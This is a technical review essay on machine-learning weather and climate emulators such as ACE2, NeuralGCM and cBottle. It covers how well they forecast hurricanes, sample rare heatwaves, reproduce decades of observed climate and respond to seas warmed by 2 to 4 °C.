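In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (October 2026), Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues tested the newer probabilistic models that Zhang and colleagues left out, comparing them with ENS on 178 tropical cyclones of at least hurricane strength. To score positions, they turned each ensemble's forecast storm centres into a probability map and checked how much probability the map gave to the storm's actual position.

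FGN, the network behind WeatherNext 2, beat ENS on about 90% of the 41 storms of 2025 that had enough data, and an operational version of GenCast did so on 78%. For 2021 to 2023, GenCast beat ENS on 68% of storms and FourCastNet 3 did so on 58%, both in versions trained only on ERA5. In 2025 the AI models' lead over ENS on the CRPS was also larger around cyclones than over the whole globe. One would expect the opposite if emulators were good only at average weather.

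Peak winds were still too weak, as they were in the AIFS. Storm strengths in both operational models stayed close to ERA5's smoothed values even after further training on ECMWF's sharper operational analyses. But storms with stronger winds had lower pressure almost as consistently as in the analyses, with a rank correlation of about −0.83 in both models and −0.88 in the analyses. This is a looser requirement than the balance of forces that FourCastNet violated, but it suggests that a model can get a storm's strength wrong and still relate its wind and pressure sensibly.

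These storms were rare, but most were probably no stronger than others in the training data, so the study doesn't test extrapolation. It also considers only storms known to have occurred, so it can't count false alarms. Chalumeau and colleagues point to another benchmark, *TCBench*, in which an American physics-based ensemble predicted storm tracks better than the AI ensembles tested, though that benchmark used different storms and models.

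### Producing rare events with emulators

Emulators may still be useful for studying events that they can't forecast reliably. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) used NeuralGCM to turn Hurricane Fiona, which moved up the Atlantic to Canada in 2022, into a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the US East Coast in 2012. The method resembles the one behind Vonich and Hakim's 30-day forecasts, but it adjusts the starting state to lower the pressure two days later near the point where Sandy came ashore, rather than to match recorded weather. It makes 1,000 adjustments, with a penalty that keeps the changes small.

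The altered Fiona turned west and deepened to 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. The new path came mainly from changes to the surrounding weather, above all to a trough of low pressure that merged with the storm. Changes to the hurricane itself had little effect on its path. None of 1,000 forecasts with random changes of about the same size produced a storm close to this one.

Those 1,000 failures suggest that the event is very unlikely, but the method cannot give its probability. The model's grid of 2.8 degrees (about 300 km) is far too coarse for a hurricane's core. The unaltered forecast gave Fiona a pressure of 976 hPa when the real storm's was near 930. Finer versions of NeuralGCM, started from the same altered state, still produced a storm deeper than Sandy, but they share the coarse version's solver and training data. Vonich and Hakim found that much of their optimized correction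 worked only in the emulator that produced it. A forecast from an independent physics-based model would be a more convincing check.

To estimate the probabilities of heatwaves, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, used an emulator only to decide which physics-based simulations to continue. They started 400 runs of the simple climate model PlaSim in early July. At set times, an emulator trained on 100 years of PlaSim output forecast how hot each run would be in early August. The algorithm copied the runs with hotter forecasts and stopped many of the others. Each copy has less weight in the final count. If a run with a weight of 1/400 is split into four, each copy has a weight of 1/1,600, so a heatwave that appears in only one copy counts as a 1-in-1,600 event.

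The team checked the results for week-long heatwaves over France and the US Midwest against 50,000 ordinary PlaSim summers. With the emulator's guidance, 400 runs gave accurate return periods (the average time between events at least that strong) up to 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary runs were accurate only up to about 50 years. For events that happen once in 10,000 years, the method produced over 100 times as many examples with the same amount of computing, although the precision of the French estimates improved only 10- to 25-fold.

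When Lancelin and colleagues instead generated 50,000 summers with the emulator alone, it got the average and spread of temperatures wrong, as well as return periods of only about a decade. The emulator was good enough to rank the runs, because PlaSim still calculated all the weather and a poor ranking would mainly waste computing time, but it was not good enough to replace PlaSim. This matters for the idea of using fast emulators to generate thousands of years of weather and count the rare extremes.

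Runs of this kind could also provide examples of extreme events that are missing from emulators' training data. Giving rare events more weight in training cannot help if the data contain none, but a physics-based model can simulate them. An emulator trained on these simulations would inherit that model's errors about extremes. Lancelin and colleagues did not test whether PlaSim's rarest heatwaves resemble real ones, and they kept its climate fixed.

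## Simulating decades of the observed climate

Simulating several decades is a different task from forecasting the weather, even when the same network does both. Two runs that start from different days in 1980 soon have unrelated weather, and after a few months almost nothing in either depends on how it began. But both are still driven by the same sea surface temperature, sea ice, sunlight and carbon dioxide. In the usual experiment, the sea temperatures and sea ice come from observations and the model simulates the atmosphere. If the model responds correctly to these conditions, every run should have the right averages, El Niño effects and long-term warming.

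Small imbalances can also add up over decades. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2025) report in *ACE2* that the first version of ACE, a climate emulator from the Allen Institute for AI, broke the global water budget by up to 0.1 mm a day at some steps. That hardly matters over a ten-day forecast. But if an error of that size always had the same sign, it would add up to about 36 mm in a year, more than all the moisture in the air, which is about 25 mm.

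### Two designs for long runs

ACE2, the second version of ACE, is a fully learned emulator with 450 million weights, a grid of about 110 km, eight vertical layers and a six-hour time step. At each step it receives the current state of the atmosphere, sea temperatures, sea ice, incoming sunlight and a single global carbon dioxide concentration. Over the ocean, the observed surface temperature replaces the network's own. Training covers only two steps, or twelve hours, at a time. Watt-Meyer and colleagues trained one version on ERA5 and another on output from SHiELD, an American physics-based model of the atmosphere.

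After every step, a fixed set of corrections balances the budgets. Negative values of moisture, rain and radiation become zero. Surface pressure then changes by the same small amount everywhere, so that the total mass of dry air stays constant. Next comes the rain:

corrected rain = rain × (average evaporation − average rise in the air's moisture) / average rain

Suppose evaporation averages 3.0 mm a day over the globe, the air's moisture rises by 0.1 mm a day and the network's rain averages 3.2 mm. Rain must then average 2.9 mm, so software multiplies the network's rain by 0.91 everywhere. Finally, it balances the moisture in each column of air by adjusting how much the wind carries in. The software makes these corrections before calculating the training loss, so the network learns with them in place.

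ACE2 does not conserve energy, which has a more complicated budget. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version that does, by shifting the temperature by the same amount everywhere at the end of each step.

ACE2 ran for 1,000 years without drifting when given the same cycle of external conditions every year. It simulates about 1,500 years a day on one GPU and uses roughly 700 times less energy than SHiELD on the same grid. It uses about 25 times less energy than SHiELD on a 400 km grid, but SHiELD was less accurate there than ACE2 trained at that resolution.

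NeuralGCM, the hybrid model, takes in sea temperatures, sea ice and sunlight, but not carbon dioxide. Its physics solver does not guarantee stability, and Watt-Meyer and colleagues note that about a third of the original model's runs became unstable before reaching 30 years. Its developers later held the global average surface pressure constant. With that change, all 37 runs in *Benchmarking atmospheric circulation variability in an AI emulator* (Baxter, Pahlavan and colleagues, 2025) stayed stable from 1980 to 2023. Newer versions that simulate rainfall are less stable. *A PMP-inspired Evaluation Framework for Assessing Deep-Learning Earth System Models* (Pallotta, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them, and only three runs, all from the same version, reached the end of 2014.

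### How closely they match the record

Watt-Meyer and colleagues ran ACE2 from 1940 to 2020 and compared its global temperature for each year with ERA5's, finding an R² of 0.93. Two SHiELD runs that differ only in their starting state reach 0.97 against each other, which is roughly the best one could hope for. ACE2's year-to-year swings were slightly too small. It matched the decade 2001–2010, which the team had kept out of training, about as well as the rest.

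When ACE2 was trained on output from SHiELD, a physics-based model, its errors in the average state over ten years were typically only 1.1 to 1.5 times the difference between two SHiELD runs. ACE2 and NeuralGCM simulated the moisture in the air during 2020 about equally well, with errors of 1.05 and 1.09 mm.

El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific, shifts rainfall across much of the world. The SHiELD-trained ACE2 reproduced this shift with an error of 0.48 mm a day per degree of Pacific warming, slightly less than the 0.54 by which two SHiELD runs differ. The first ACE, trained on sea temperatures that repeated every year, had an error of 0.64. *Hierarchical testing of a hybrid machine learning-physics global atmosphere model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) reports that NeuralGCM also captures the response but overestimates it.

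ACE2 produced 28% more tropical cyclones than ERA5, with about the right share in each ocean basin. Real cyclones leave trails of cold water, so the sea temperatures supplied to the network might have contained information about where past storms had been. To test this, the team replaced those temperatures with long-term averages, and the number and distribution of cyclones hardly changed.

An emulator can simulate climate well without making the best weather forecasts. ACE2's five-day temperature forecasts were about half a day behind those of ECMWF's physics-based model in skill, and another day behind GraphCast's.

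### Picking one version out of many

Watt-Meyer and colleagues trained four copies of each network, which differed only in their random starting weights. After every pass through the training data, they ran eight five-year simulations and scored the errors in the average state. For each copy, they kept the weights from the pass with the best score. They then chose among the copies using twelve more five-year runs spread over 1940 to 2000.

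One of the four SHiELD-trained copies followed yearly temperatures much worse than the others. The published ACE2 is the best of a batch, so a team that trained only one copy might get a poor one. The selection favours little besides a low average bias. Because the score compares averages over all the runs, a copy that was too warm in the 1940s and too cold in the 1990s could still score well. Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking regional thermodynamic trends in an AI emulator*, add that a global error score can stay low while errors move from one region to another. Regional trends are a harder test than the average state because neither training nor selection optimises for them.

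### Regional trends and slow cycles

Rucker and colleagues ran ACE2 and NeuralGCM 37 times each and compared their trends for 1981 to 2014 with those in ERA5 and a large set of physics-based models. They counted a trend as captured if the ERA5 value fell within the middle 90% of a model's runs.

| Trend | ACE2 | NeuralGCM | Physics-based models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster warming in the Arctic | Captured | Captured | Captured |
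| Warming high above the tropics | Captured | Captured | Too strong |
| Extreme heat, Western Europe | Captured | Captured | Captured |
| Extreme heat, US Midwest | Missed | Captured | Too strong |
| Drying, US Southwest | Missed, but closest | Missed | Missed |
| Drying, southern South America | Captured | Missed | Missed |

The result high above the tropics is the most impressive, because physics-based models have had trouble there for years, probably due to their approximations of rising moist air. NeuralGCM's success in the Midwest is weaker evidence of skill, since ERA5 has no statistically significant trend there and NeuralGCM's trends in extreme heat are generally close to zero. Both AI models underestimated the rise in extreme heat in the US Southwest. Neither includes soil moisture, which may explain some of their trouble with heat and drying.

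The team was surprised that ACE2 often did better than NeuralGCM, which has a physics solver. They suggest this is because ACE2 receives carbon dioxide as an input, and because NeuralGCM's network may have to use some of its capacity to compensate for drift in the solver.

Baxter and Pahlavan's team examined winds and waves in ACE2 and NeuralGCM. Both models reproduced tropical waves and the interaction of storms with the jet streams, which take days to weeks, but they failed on slower cycles. One of these is the quasi-biennial oscillation, a cycle of about 28 months in which the wind high above the equator reverses direction. None of the 37 ACE2 runs produced a regular cycle. In NeuralGCM's runs, the wind mostly stayed in one direction, often the one in which it had started. Most physics-based models also simulate this cycle poorly, although some have a period close to the real one.

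Training on short steps is a likely cause. The wind changes by up to 40 metres per second between the two phases, which last about 14 months each. This is only about 0.02 metres per second per six-hour step, so a network that did not model the cycle would have almost the same training loss. Coarse layers may also contribute, since ACE2 has only one layer above about 20 km. Training on long-run statistics, as some teams have done with small chaotic systems, might help, but a cycle this slow would need very long rollouts.

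### What the sea temperatures supply

Some of a model's apparent skill in these tests comes from its inputs. Air temperature over the ocean closely follows the temperature of the water below, so *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) excludes the oceans when it compares surface temperatures. The Arctic result is probably due in large part to the supplied sea ice.

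The sea accounts for a smaller share of the warming over land, but still about two thirds of it in physics-based models. *Benchmarking AIMIP models over the satellite era* (Baxter, Rucker and colleagues, 2026) reports that land warmed by 0.96 °C between 1981 and 2014 in ERA5. Physics-based models given all the observed conditions warm by 0.90 °C on average. They warm by 0.60 °C when only sea temperatures and ice follow the record, and carbon dioxide and other outside influences stay at preindustrial levels.

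In ACE2, by contrast, the land warming depends on the carbon dioxide input. The model reproduces the warming when given observed sea temperatures and carbon dioxide, but when Baxter and colleagues held carbon dioxide fixed and let the seas warm as observed, the land warming disappeared. Watt-Meyer and colleagues had found something similar in the SHiELD-trained version. With carbon dioxide fixed, the model correctly stopped cooling the stratosphere, but it also lost much of its warming near the surface, which is physically wrong.

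Sea temperature and carbon dioxide rose together throughout the training data. Suppose land always warms by 1.5 °C for each degree of sea warming, and carbon dioxide happens to rise by 100 parts per million while the sea warms by one degree. A rule that predicts land warming from sea temperature alone will fit the record as well as one that predicts 0.015 °C of warming per part per million of carbon dioxide. If the sea then warms by a degree while carbon dioxide stays fixed, the first rule predicts 1.5 °C of land warming and the second predicts none.

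To break the link between sea temperature and carbon dioxide, Clark and colleagues ran nine new five-year simulations with SHiELD, a physics-based model. They warmed the sea by 1 °C a year and, every 30 days, reset carbon dioxide to a random level between one quarter and four times a central value. Adding these runs to the training data let ACE learn the two effects separately, with about 25% fewer samples than earlier versions needed. This works only with a simulated climate, because ERA5 contains a single history in which both rose.

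### Eight emulators under one protocol

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) is the first large comparison of such models. Seven of the eight entries trained on ERA5 data only up to 2014, leaving 2015 to 2024 for testing, but DLESyM's training data ran to mid-2016. All eight then simulated 1979 to 2024 from observed sea temperatures and sea ice. The rules forbid carbon dioxide as an input, because a network can infer the date from its steady rise and learn when particular events happened. The table combines the comparison with the land results of Baxter and colleagues.

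| Emulator | How it works | Land warming, 1981–2014 | Test years, 2015–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM (two versions) | Physics solver with a network | Close to ERA5 | Follows the warming |
| ACE2.1 | Six-hour steps | Very weak | Too cold |
| DLESyM | Six-hour steps | Too weak | Follows the warming |
| ArchesWeather (two versions) | Daily averages | About the right size, with sudden jumps | Follows the warming |
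| cBottle-1.3 | Generates each state separately | Close to ERA5 | Too cold |
| MD-1.5 | Monthly steps | Slight cooling | Too cold |

Most entries had smaller average errors than GFDL-CM4, the physics-based model in the comparison, partly because they trained on ERA5, the same dataset used to score them. Their response to El Niño was also slightly better. Trends varied much more across the emulators. For land warming, 90% of the emulator runs fell between −0.28 and 1.18 °C, compared with 0.63 to 1.06 °C for physics-based models. Across measures of temperature and humidity, the spread among emulators was two to six times that among physics-based models. ACE2.1 barely warms, probably because it has no carbon dioxide input, unlike the otherwise similar ACE2.

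The emulators match some real trends for the wrong reasons. Most reproduce the observed cooling of the lower stratosphere, even though carbon dioxide and ozone caused that cooling and neither is an input. The networks have presumably learned that the stratosphere tends to be cooler when the seas are warmer. Part of the land temperature trend in ArchesWeather comes from an abrupt jump at some point between 1981 and 1994.

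The clearest case is cBottle-1.3. The correlation between its equatorial winds and the observed 28-month cycle is 0.98 from 1980 to 2014, but −0.1 from 2015. The model generates each state separately, given the date and the sea temperatures, so it cannot carry a cycle forward. Baxter and colleagues conclude that it was retrieving the winds that had accompanied each pattern of sea temperature in training.

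Models that step forward in time don't just replay the observed record. Summer winds over the North Atlantic and Europe have shifted into a stronger wave pattern. An index of this trend is 3.70 metres per second in ERA5, higher than in any run of any emulator or physics-based model. The emulators produced a weak trend even though their training data contained the full one.

### Adding an ocean

An emulator that takes sea temperatures as input is also given El Niño, and only has to get its effects right. When the emulator is coupled to an ocean model, El Niño is no longer supplied as an input. *ACE2-NEMO* (Antonio, Strommen and colleagues, 2026) couples ACE2, without retraining it, to a full-depth, physics-based ocean model.

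The combination ran stably for at least a century, with some corrections. Without a correction to the water budget, sea level fell by about a metre a year, even though ACE2 balances its own moisture, partly because river flow followed a fixed yearly cycle that did not depend on the rain. The direction of heat flow over sea ice was sometimes wrong, so the team replaced ACE2's values there with values calculated from standard formulas.

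El Niño almost vanished because ACE2's winds and radiation respond too weakly to changes in the tropical Pacific, so warm and cold spells don't grow or last as they should. In simulations of 1950 to 2020, air temperature evolved realistically until about 1980, after which the sea surface cooled, apparently because ACE2 exaggerated a decline in the sunlight reaching it. These faults could not appear in runs that reset the sea temperature at every step.

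In *FASST*, Aggarwal, Watson-Parris and Chapman (2026) simplified the atmosphere by using a network that keeps no atmospheric state. Every six hours, the network calculates the exchange of heat and other quantities directly from the ocean and ice, so errors cannot build up in the atmosphere. Coupled to a learned sea-ice model and a physics-based ocean, it ran for 140 years with an average sea temperature of 291.30 K, against 291.25 K in the physics-based climate model CESM2. Its El Niño swings were about 60% as large as CESM2's, at 0.62 °C compared with 1.02 °C.

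Other teams emulate the ocean as well. *GCMagicc v1* (2026) describes two such systems, DLESyM in its original coupled form and SamudrACE, which joins ACE2 to the ocean emulator Samudra. SamudrACE trained on a physics-based simulation of the preindustrial climate with constant outside conditions, so its training data contain no warming. Observations are a poor substitute for simulations below the ocean's surface. Antonio and colleagues point out that good measurements of the Atlantic's overturning circulation, which varies over decades to centuries, began only in 2004.

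## Simulating a climate warmer than the training data

Projections for the end of this century reach about 4 °C of warming, depending on emissions. ERA5 contains no year from such a climate, and there are no observations of 2100 to test an emulator against. Researchers therefore use a test that climate modellers have long applied to physics-based models. They raise the sea surface temperature everywhere by the same amount, usually 2 or 4 °C, leave carbon dioxide unchanged and let the simulated atmosphere adjust. The model's response is the difference between this run and one with ordinary sea temperatures.

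Because the reference answer comes from a physics-based model rather than observations, a mismatch shows only that an emulator departs from physics-based theory and simulation. A mismatch is more serious where such models agree and theory explains the result, as with global rainfall rising by about 3% per degree of warming and land warming more than the sea. The models disagree about how much sunlight clouds will reflect in a warmer climate, so an emulator that differs from one of them on clouds may not be wrong.

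Land warms more than the sea because the air over it is drier. Warmer seas put more water vapour into the air, and the vapour releases heat when it condenses higher up, so the upper air warms more than the sea surface. Winds spread that warmth over the continents. Air rising over dry land has little vapour to condense and cools quickly with height, so the ground must warm more than the sea to match the warmer air above.

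### Seas two degrees warmer

In *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models*, Zhang and Merlis (2025) ran four models with seas 2 °C warmer than normal: AM4, an American physics-based model, and three AI models trained on ERA5 (ACE2, cBottle and the hybrid NeuralGCM). Each run simulated ten years. In the table, "heaviest rain" means the amount that falls on the wettest day in a thousand.

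| Response | AM4 | NeuralGCM | ACE2 | cBottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land temperature | Rises more than the sea's | Rises more than the sea's | Rises in some regions, falls in others | Rises too little |
| Global rainfall | Up about 3% per degree | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| Heaviest tropical rain, per degree | Up 4.6% | Up 3.8% | Up 3.1% | Up 4.5% |
| Air high above the tropics | Warms much more than the surface | Warms much more than the surface | Warms about as much as the surface | Warms about as much as the surface |
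| High-altitude westerly winds | Strengthen | Strengthen | No clear pattern | No clear pattern |
| Net energy lost to space | Rises | Not an output | Rises too little | Falls |

The worst failure is in the last row. A warmer planet should lose more energy to space, which limits the warming. In cBottle it gains energy instead, so the planet would keep warming without end if the sea could respond.

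Surprisingly, all three models got the global increase in rainfall about right. Zhang and Merlis think the training data explain this. Warm air can hold more vapour, and this relationship is visible in any day of ERA5 data. In the tropics, little rain falls until a column of air holds about 50 mm of water vapour, and above that, rainfall increases steeply. A network that has learned both relationships can produce more rain in a warmer world without having been trained on one.

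The match is partly luck, though, because two errors roughly cancel in the average. The 50 mm threshold should rise with warming, since warmer air needs more vapour to become saturated. It rose by about 10 mm in NeuralGCM, close to the shift in AM4, but by less in the other two models, which tends to produce too much rain. All three models also intensified rain too little in the wettest air, which has the opposite effect.

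ACE2's trouble over land fits earlier experiments, which found that its land warming depends on the carbon dioxide input. Zhang and Merlis held that input fixed. But Clark and colleagues point out that ACE2.1 responded less realistically to uniformly warmer seas than ArchesWeather and DLESyM, even though none of the three models has a carbon dioxide input. Carbon dioxide therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the design of the network may also matter.

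When Zhang and Merlis warmed only patches of the sea, cBottle's energy balance responded in the right direction. ERA5 contains similar patches of warm water during El Niño, but no example of every ocean being 2 °C warmer at once.

NeuralGCM came closest to AM4, and Zhang and Merlis attribute much of this to its physics solver, which keeps winds consistent with temperature differences. But these results come only from runs that stayed stable. When the team raised the sea temperatures they had used for ACE2 by 2 °C, NeuralGCM became unstable, so they gave it a different set. It also drifted and eventually failed on several kinds of Nvidia chip, so they switched to Google's chips.

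### NeuralGCM at three and four degrees

In most regions, sea temperatures rarely vary naturally by more than 2 °C from year to year, so larger increases go further outside the training data. Chen and colleagues raised sea temperatures in NeuralGCM by up to 4 °C. They ran three 36-year simulations with 2 and 4 °C of warming, and 20 one-year simulations at each whole degree. For comparison, they used seven physics-based models with seas 4 °C warmer. The table gives the global response per degree of sea warming.

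| Model and run | Sea warming | Warming of air near the surface, per degree | Increase in rainfall, per degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based models | 4 °C | 1.05 °C | 3.4% |
| NeuralGCM, 36 years | 2 °C | 0.97 °C | 4.2% |
| NeuralGCM, 36 years | 4 °C | 0.75 °C | 4.1% |
| NeuralGCM, one year | 1 °C | 1.01 °C | 3.8% |
| NeuralGCM, one year | 2 °C | 0.94 °C | 3.8% |
| NeuralGCM, one year | 3 °C | 0.89 °C | 3.8% |
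| NeuralGCM, one year | 4 °C | 0.89 °C | 3.7% |

With seas 4 °C warmer, the air warmed by about 3.0 °C in the long NeuralGCM runs, compared with 4.2 °C in the physics-based models. Chen and colleagues attribute the shortfall to missing land processes, such as the drying of soil. That would explain some shortfall at every level of warming, but not why it is so much larger at 4 °C than at 2 °C. Drift may also contribute, since NeuralGCM's developers had earlier found that at 4 °C its global temperature drifted back towards its present-day value. The one-year runs at 4 °C had a smaller shortfall and would have had less time to drift, but they also differed in using averaged sea temperatures.

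The rainfall figures look better than they are, because rainfall in the long 4 °C runs rose by 5.4% per degree of air warming, compared with 3.3% in the physics-based models.

NeuralGCM's wind pattern matched the physics-based models less closely. In those models, the westerly jets shift towards the poles by about 0.4 degrees of latitude per degree of warming in both hemispheres. In NeuralGCM, the northern jet did not shift significantly, and the southern jet moved 0.6 degrees towards the equator.

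The air high above the tropics also cooled far too much, at altitudes where temperatures change little in the physics-based models. Chen and colleagues suspect that NeuralGCM learned the observed link between warmer seas and a cooler stratosphere, and applied it to an experiment in which neither carbon dioxide nor ozone had changed.

### Training on simulated warmer climates

A physics-based model can simulate the warmer climates that are missing from the observed record. *Transfer Learning for Emulating Ocean Climate Variability across CO2 forcing* (2024), an early workshop paper, found that ocean emulators did not automatically work in a warmer climate, but that a little extra training on data from a similar climate could fix this.

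Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2-SOM*, did this for the atmosphere. They ran the physics-based model SHiELD with one, two and four times the 1997 level of carbon dioxide, and trained ACE2 on 40 years from each climate. Here the sea has to respond to the gas, so they joined the atmosphere to a slab ocean, a single well-mixed layer of water of depth h:

ρ c h × dT/dt = F + Q

T is the temperature of the layer, ρ and c are the density and specific heat of water, F is the heat flowing in from the atmosphere, and Q is a fixed estimate of the heat that currents bring. Quadrupling carbon dioxide initially traps roughly 8 watts of extra heat per square metre. If all of that heat went into a layer 50 metres deep, the water would warm by about 1.3 °C in the first year.

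The test climate had three times the 1997 level of carbon dioxide, a level absent from the training data. For every simulated field, ACE2-SOM's errors relative to SHiELD were 54–96% smaller than those of a coarser version of SHiELD with a 400 km grid. ACE2-SOM also reproduced the pattern of warming to within 0.6 °C on average, and its heaviest rainfall increased by about 6% per degree of warming, as in SHiELD. It uses less energy to run than SHiELD, but counting the 120 simulated years of training data and the four copies the team trained, it has to replace about 250 years of SHiELD simulation before it saves energy overall.

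ACE2-SOM did less well on two harder tests. In one, carbon dioxide rose by 2% a year for 70 years. The emulator's surface temperature and rainfall stayed close to SHiELD's, but its stratosphere changed in sudden jumps. In the other, carbon dioxide quadrupled instantly. The real atmosphere would warm gradually along with the sea, but ACE2-SOM's atmosphere shifted within about three months to the state it would have after the sea had finished warming, gaining heat that its energy budget did not account for.

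In 2024 Clark and colleagues suspected that ACE2-SOM was mostly estimating the typical climate for a given level of carbon dioxide instead of calculating the next six hours. A further experiment supports this. They changed only the carbon dioxide and kept the state of the atmosphere and sea fixed. The heat radiated upwards by the ground depends on its temperature, so it should have stayed the same, but in ACE2-SOM it changed. In the training data, a hotter surface had always gone with more carbon dioxide.

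The 2026 study by Clark and colleagues broke this link by adding SHiELD runs that vary the two independently. A new version of the emulator, trained partly on these runs, reproduced SHiELD's response to seas 4 °C warmer with a typical error of 0.22 °C. It also warmed at the right speed after an abrupt quadrupling of carbon dioxide, while control versions trained on the same number of years without the extra runs did not. Forcing the controls to conserve energy only partly slowed their response. The emulator trained with the extra runs nearly conserved energy without being forced to.

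The new emulator can still become unstable in long runs. The team ran it for 1,000 simulated years in each of four climates, and three of the runs were stable. In the fourth, the water in the stratosphere fell almost to zero within a year, at around year 506, and the surface then warmed by 1.6 °C in about eight years. The cause is unknown, though the team's other experiments suggest that neither the extra runs nor the energy correction is mainly responsible.

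The emulator also responds to only one greenhouse gas. Methane, nitrous oxide and aerosols (fine particles such as soot and sulphates) have all changed the climate, and aerosols are harder to represent because their effect differs from place to place. In the runs with a slab ocean, sea ice follows the same cycle every year. Melting ice would expose dark water that absorbs more sunlight, so these runs leave out an important cause of polar warming.

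### Learned clouds in a warmer climate

Another approach replaces only part of a physics-based model. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decadal Hybrid GCM Simulation Using Deep-Learning-Based Cloud and Convection Parameterization*, replaced the approximations of clouds and rising moist air in the American climate model CAM5 with a neural network. They trained the network only on one year of present-day climate simulated by SPCAM, a much slower version of the model that runs a small cloud simulation inside every grid column.

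With seas 4 °C warmer, the hybrid ran for ten years without drifting. Its rainfall pattern was about as close to SPCAM's as ordinary CAM5's was, with typical errors of 0.92 mm a day for the hybrid and 0.89 for CAM5. Surface temperatures over land and sea ice were on average 0.54 °C warmer than SPCAM's in the hybrid and 0.92 °C colder in CAM5. Since CAM5 was never meant to copy SPCAM, this comparison mostly shows that the hybrid is about as close to its target as another physics-based model is. The hybrid did better than CAM5 on heavy rain, reproducing most of SPCAM's increase, while CAM5's increase was much smaller. It did worse on cloud water, which it overestimated, and its air was too dry.

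Earlier attempts at this had failed. In 2018 Rasp and colleagues trained a network on the present climate of an imaginary planet covered in water, and it worked with seas 2 °C warmer but made large errors at 4 °C. To find out why their own network did better, Han and colleagues retrained it with parts of its input removed. Without information from the previous two half-hour steps, the hybrid crashed after 28 days in the present climate and after 10 in the warm one. Without sunlight, surface heat radiation and the share of land in each cell, it ran stably but put too much rain over the tropical oceans and too little over Africa and the Amazon. The importance of the previous steps may be specific to this model, because another group's hybrid was no more stable with them.

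Han and colleagues conclude that the network learned the physics of clouds as well as statistical relationships, but their experiments don't distinguish this from a more modest explanation. The network works on one column of air at a time, and a column over a warmer Spain may look much like one over today's Sahara. Much of the warm climate would then be a rearrangement of columns like those in its training data, similar to the translocation seen with storms. Either way, the hybrid's large-scale winds and radiation still came from ordinary equations.

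### Matching the statistics and missing the response

ACE2 and cBottle simulate the present climate well and respond badly to a warmer sea. This may seem odd, but a simple example shows how a model can have exactly the right long-run statistics and the wrong response. Take two systems that random noise dW keeps disturbing:

System A: dx = −x dt + √2 dW

System B: dx = −0.1x dt + √0.2 dW

In both systems, x wanders around zero and in the long run has a normal distribution with a variance of 1. If we add a constant push of 0.1 to each, the average in system A moves to 0.1, where the pull back towards zero balances the push. In system B the pull is ten times weaker, so the average moves to 1.

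The two systems do differ in how long their natural fluctuations last. In system A the correlation between x now and x after a time t is e^(−t), and in system B it is e^(−0.1t). A small nudge from outside fades at the same rates. This is the simplest case of the fluctuation–dissipation theorem, which says that a system's natural fluctuations contain enough information to predict its response to a small push. For a constant push f and a pull of strength a, the average shifts by

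f × ∫₀^∞ e^(−at) dt = f/a

An emulator that matches both the distribution and the fluctuations over time can therefore get the response right, if its data include every variable that matters.

Falasca (2026), in *Probing forced responses and causality in data-driven climate emulators*, examines what happens when the data do not. His test system has one slow variable and two fast ones:

dx₁ = (−2x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 0.1x₃ + x₁x₂) dt

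dx₂ = (−0.2x₁ − x₁² − 60x₂) dt + 12 dW₂

dx₃ = (−0.1x₁ − 40x₃) dt + 8 dW₃

The slow variable x₁ represents something like the state of the ocean, and the fast variables represent the weather. In a milder version where the variables change at similar speeds, a network trained on a very long record of all three reproduced both the long-run statistics and the response to a push. Falasca then trained a network on only x₁ from the fast-and-slow version, as when observations miss the small scales, and had it represent the other two variables as random noise.

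Because x₂ multiplies x₁ in the first equation, it disturbs x₁ more strongly when x₁ is large. With noise of constant size, the learned model got the distribution of x₁ wrong, and a push did not change the variance of x₁ as it should have. Making the noise depend on x₁ corrected the distribution, but the effect of a push still faded too slowly. Averaging the record over ten steps before training fixed most of this, because it removed the quick fluctuations that the one-variable model could not follow.

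Both kinds of noise gave almost the same mean response, so looking only at the mean would have missed part of the problem. The variance matters for climate because it affects how often extreme heat occurs.

ERA5 covers only some of the states the climate can reach, so a model that fits it well may still be wrong about a warmer climate. The same problem arises when training data miss a basin of attraction or include only some values of a conserved quantity.

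Falasca argues that in this situation a small model built for one purpose is often a better choice than an emulator of everything. His example estimates how the pattern of sea temperatures affects the energy the Earth loses to space. It has 21 variables, made up of 20 patterns of sea temperature and one global energy flow, all averaged over months. He trained it on 600 simulated years with constant carbon dioxide, then gave it the sea temperatures from a run in which carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year. With the direct effect of the gas subtracted, the trend in the energy flow was −0.034 watts per square metre per year in the small model and −0.043 in the full climate model. In the small model, as in physics-based experiments, warming in the western Pacific increases the energy lost to space while warming in the eastern Pacific reduces it.

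The small model captures about four fifths of the trend after training on an unforced climate, so the fluctuations contained information about the response. But it covers only sea temperature and energy, and it leaves out slow ocean changes. With only 7,200 months of data, its estimates of how the variance responds changed each time Falasca retrained the noise, so he does not report them.

His doubts about general-purpose emulators apply mainly to those trained on observations. Clark and colleagues got a general-purpose emulator to respond correctly by training it on simulations in which the climate forcing had been deliberately changed.

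### Inside and outside the training range

The results line up fairly well once the tests are sorted by what the training data covered.

| Model | Training data | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE2-SOM | Settled climates at 1, 2 and 4 times the 1997 carbon dioxide | Settled climate at 3 times | Accurate |
| ACE2-SOM | The same | Sudden jump from 1 to 4 times | Atmosphere warms far too fast |
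| ACE with independent variation (2026) | Adds seas up to 5 °C warmer, with carbon dioxide from a quarter to 16 times | Seas 4 °C warmer | Accurate |
| ACE2 trained on ERA5 | Observed climate | Seas 2 °C warmer | Some land cools |
| NeuralGCM | Observed climate, 2001–2018 | Seas 2 °C warmer | Mostly right below the stratosphere |
| NeuralGCM | The same | Seas 4 °C warmer | Warms about 30% too little in long runs |
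| CAM5 with learned clouds | One simulated year of the present climate | Seas 4 °C warmer | About as close to its target as a physics-based model |

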